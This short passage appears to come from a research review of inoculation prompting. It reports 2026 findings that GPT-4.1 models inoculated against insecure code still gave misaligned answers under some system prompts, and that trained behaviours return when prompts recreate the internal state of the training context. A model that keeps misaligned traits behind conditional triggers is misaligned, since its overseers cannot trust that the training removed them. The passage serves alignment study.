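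Inoculated models do not lose the trait entirely. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code still gave misaligned answers under several system prompts, some of them benign. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought a behaviour back most strongly when they put the model in an internal state close to the one the training prompt had produced. This second result is correlational and covers two behaviours in one family of models, but it suggests that the models tied the trait to the training context, much as a classifier that follows colour may still have learned something about shape.
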